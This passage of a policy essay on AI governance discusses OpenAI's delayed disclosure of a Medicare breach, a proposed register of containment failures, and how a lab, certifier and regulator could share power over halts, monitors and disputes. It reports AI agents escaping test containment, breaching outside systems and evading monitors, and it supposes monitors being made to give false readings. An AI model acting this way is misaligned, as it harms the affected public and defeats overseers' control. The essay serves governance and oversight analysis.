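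OpenAI's approach to publication added to the confusion. On 16 September it published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, with six examples that did not include the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware explains that incidents affecting outsiders go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track", partly for security reasons. Announcing a weakness before the victim has repaired it could help other attackers. That is a reason to delay telling the public, but the victim needs to know at once.

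In a three-agency system, the lab, the certifier and the regulator would each have had information to pass on. This comparison treats OpenAI as the lab and assumes that the certifier's work includes the equipment that contains and monitors agents during tests.

| When | Who knew | Lab | Certifier | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the July attack | Some OpenAI staff and, reportedly, managers | The staff's warnings | Whether the test environment met its standard | An order to tighten or pause the tests |
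| 16–21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Its records of what the agents did | A warning to every other user of the same containment equipment | A request that all developers search their records |
| 19 June to 12 August | Apparently nobody at first, then OpenAI's security team | The breach, as soon as its search found it | Why the monitors raised no alarm | Nothing until the lab or a monitor reported |
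| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI's security team | The incident report and supporting evidence | Whether other monitors had the same weakness | A call to a named official in Canberra |
| 10–19 September | Services Australia, then more of the government | Technical help for investigators | Advice on preventing a repeat | Confirmation that the right ministers knew |

Each of these many messages could end up in an inbox that somebody checks once a day. A clear duty to report could still have helped, because OpenAI decided for itself when to tell Australia and which address to use.

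On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the recommendations include having officials consider reporting deadlines but do not create a duty to report. His government also plans a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and hopes to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

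### The scientists' proposal for one register

A group of 420 scientists published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) on 13 October. They want organisations that build or test models with strong hacking skills to keep those models disconnected from the internet by default. They also want an international body to write standards for safely giving such models more access, and to keep a record of containment failures. Developers would have to report every security incident involving such a failure, and the reports would eventually become public.

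The letter does not ask for a body that could fine a company or halt a model, though some headlines called the proposed body an international regulator. The proposed body's standards would resemble part of the certifier's work, and its register would serve everyone. National governments would presumably have to make reporting compulsory.

The cases from the summer support a register fairly well. News of the attack on Hugging Face led to the discovery of the Medicare breach and of Anthropic's three, so one report can lead to the discovery of several other failures. A single register also gives developers one place to report. Its main drawback is that a list of unrepaired weaknesses would be very valuable to an attacker, so the body would have to protect recent entries and publish them later.

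CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who did not sign the letter, has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and not a threat to humanity's existence. That is hardly an objection to this proposal, since the letter accepts that the incidents can be seen as lapses in ordinary security, and engineers learn from failures by recording them. A few days before the letter appeared, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The act could make developers accountable to the EU, but it would not by itself have got OpenAI's warning to Canberra.

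Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a broader "technology stability board" that would regulate the testing and release of models and receive incident reports, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026). One board would avoid some of the handovers in a three-agency system. But developers might report less openly to a body that could block their next product, the same worry that led German industry to ask for a testing institute separate from regulators. If reporting to a register were compulsory, reserving the heaviest penalties for concealment could deal with this reluctance.

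Governments and seven companies took a smaller step on 9 November, when they backed better incident reporting and clearer responsibilities in an appeal launched by President Macron. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or penalties in the French announcement. The companies included Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the developers whose models had escaped, so a voluntary register could begin with them.

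### Rules for agencies that depend on each other

In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), the American legal scholars Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi argued that Congress often has good reasons for dividing authority among agencies with overlapping duties, and that improving coordination can be better than merging the agencies. The coordination tools they describe include duties to consult, written agreements between agencies, joint rules and direction from the president.

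A duty to consult might only require the regulator to ask for the certifier's opinion, or it might require the regulator to answer that opinion in public. The strongest version requires the certifier's consent, which gives the certifier a veto. Written agreements between agencies are quick to make and easy to change, but courts usually can't enforce them. Joint rules take more work but prevent contradictory orders. In 2010, for example, two American agencies jointly issued rules on cars' greenhouse gas emissions and fuel economy, so manufacturers could plan for both at once.

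An international system would have no president to make the agencies cooperate. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposes a paper that would compare three ways of coordinating AI bodies at the UN level: a council, a mechanism linking existing agencies, and an observatory. A council could presumably settle disagreements if governments gave it the power, while an observatory would mainly collect and publish information. Camelli and de Mooij also point out that the UN gave its new annual dialogue on AI no extra money from the regular budget. Coordination in an emergency needs staff who answer messages at night, so a mechanism without a budget would probably not work.

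The founding law or treaty would have to answer a few questions that goodwill alone will not settle.

### Can the regulator stop the public lab?

In the 2024 version of the three-agency plan, the regulator has formal authority to stop the lab, but it would need more than a general ban on dangerous AI to do so quickly. The simplest rule is that a halt takes effect at once and the lab can appeal afterwards. The alternative is to require the governing assembly's approval first, which protects the lab from mistaken halts but lets a dangerous run continue while delegates deliberate.

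An immediate halt will sometimes be a mistake. Suppose a lab spends $15 billion a year, or about $41 million a day, and the regulator halts it ten times for five days each. If nine of those halts are mistakes, they waste at most about $1.9 billion, even if the whole lab stands idle each time. That loss is worth accepting if the tenth halt prevents a catastrophe that would cost much more, but not if it prevents only a minor fault. The regulator could reduce the waste by stopping a single training run instead of the whole lab.

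A halt should also expire unless somebody renews it, since a hostile regulator could otherwise close the lab indefinitely. With a deadline, the regulator might run out of time before it understood the danger, so an independent tribunal could extend the halt if the regulator showed that it was still investigating a specific problem. The lab should not be able to end a halt just by showing that nobody had proved the model dangerous, because the least understood models would then be the easiest to release.

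### Who acts when a certificate fails?

Suppose the certifier discovers that one type of monitor can be made to give false readings. It could withdraw the certificate, but that would not stop any chips from running. The regulator could stop them, but its engineers might not understand how serious the fault was. Unless a rule says which body must act, each could reasonably expect the other to.

The automatic shutdown in the draft superintelligence treaty would not require anyone to make a decision, but it might stop chips in several countries on the same afternoon, including some that hospitals and banks depended on. The certifier would know how much damage its announcement would cause, and might keep looking for reasons to postpone it.

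A better rule would require the certifier to announce a credible fault within, say, 24 hours and leave the response to the regulator. The regulator would then have 72 hours to decide whether to send inspectors, limit the largest training runs or switch chips off. If it missed the deadline, only the largest training runs would stop automatically. This would give a cheater up to four days, which might be enough to finish part of a forbidden run, but it would avoid making the certifier responsible for shutting down a hospital's computers.

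### Who settles disputes?

The governing assembly could decide quickly, but its members would share the lab's profits and have political allies to protect. A court or tribunal would be more independent but probably slower. It would also need technical experts, because disagreements about whether a monitor was accurate are mostly about facts. The tribunal could appoint its own engineers to assess those facts and leave judges to interpret the treaty.

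States could disable a tribunal without leaving the treaty by blocking the appointment of new judges. The United States did this to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. An AI treaty could keep its tribunal working by letting judges stay in office until their successors arrive, but states that disliked a judge might then have to accept that judge for years.

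The treaty would also need to specify whether the lab may keep training during a dispute. If it may, the lab has a reason to drag out the case, but if it must stop, a rival state has a reason to start one. The treaty could require the lab to stop only if the regulator brings the case or supports a member state's complaint, though a state that distrusted the regulator would find this unfair.

### Which body should come first?

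The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative wanted to start on the lab early to attract members. But if the lab came first, it would have investors, employees and perhaps a frontier model before anybody could overrule it. It would then have the means and a reason to argue for a weak regulator. The same could happen if states created the lab and the regulator on the same day, since the lab could hire people while the regulator was still waiting for its rules.

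Starting with the regulator avoids this, but the regulator would have no certified monitors. It could use human inspectors and company records for a year or two, as most national regulators would. The certifier could start small, with a secure line between two governments, but it might spend years perfecting equipment for a treaty that is never agreed.

States could set up the scientists' register before any of the three bodies, because it needs no frontier model or new hardware. Its records would show the other bodies which failures were common. States could then set up the certifier and the regulator together, and forbid the lab to begin large training runs until the regulator had shown that it could stop one. Poorer states would wait longer for the benefits meant to persuade them to join, but members could offer them access to existing models in the meantime.

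### Testing for shared mistakes and lost messages

States could test whether the regulator and the certifier miss the same problems by giving their staff the same 200 records of AI agents at work, each containing a known fault. Suppose each group misses 20 faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, both groups should miss only about two of the same faults. If both miss the same 15, adding the second group's review cuts the number of missed faults only from 20 to 15, and the two bodies are much less independent than they appear. States could then change one group's AI tools or training and repeat the test to look for the cause of the shared mistakes.

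To test whether messages get lost between agencies, two governments could send 40 realistic notices of invented incidents over a year, some at weekends and some involving a faulty certificate. Half would go to one team with all the powers and half to three separate teams that had to work together. A referee would record how long each notice took to reach somebody who could act, and whether that person made the right decision. Officials would have to know that drills were possible, so that nobody closed a real data centre by mistake.

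If the single team was faster and made no more mistakes, mutual checking would not be a good enough reason to have separate agencies. Separate agencies would be worth the extra handovers if they corrected serious mistakes that the single team let through, especially when the referee told every team's head that a minister wanted the model released.
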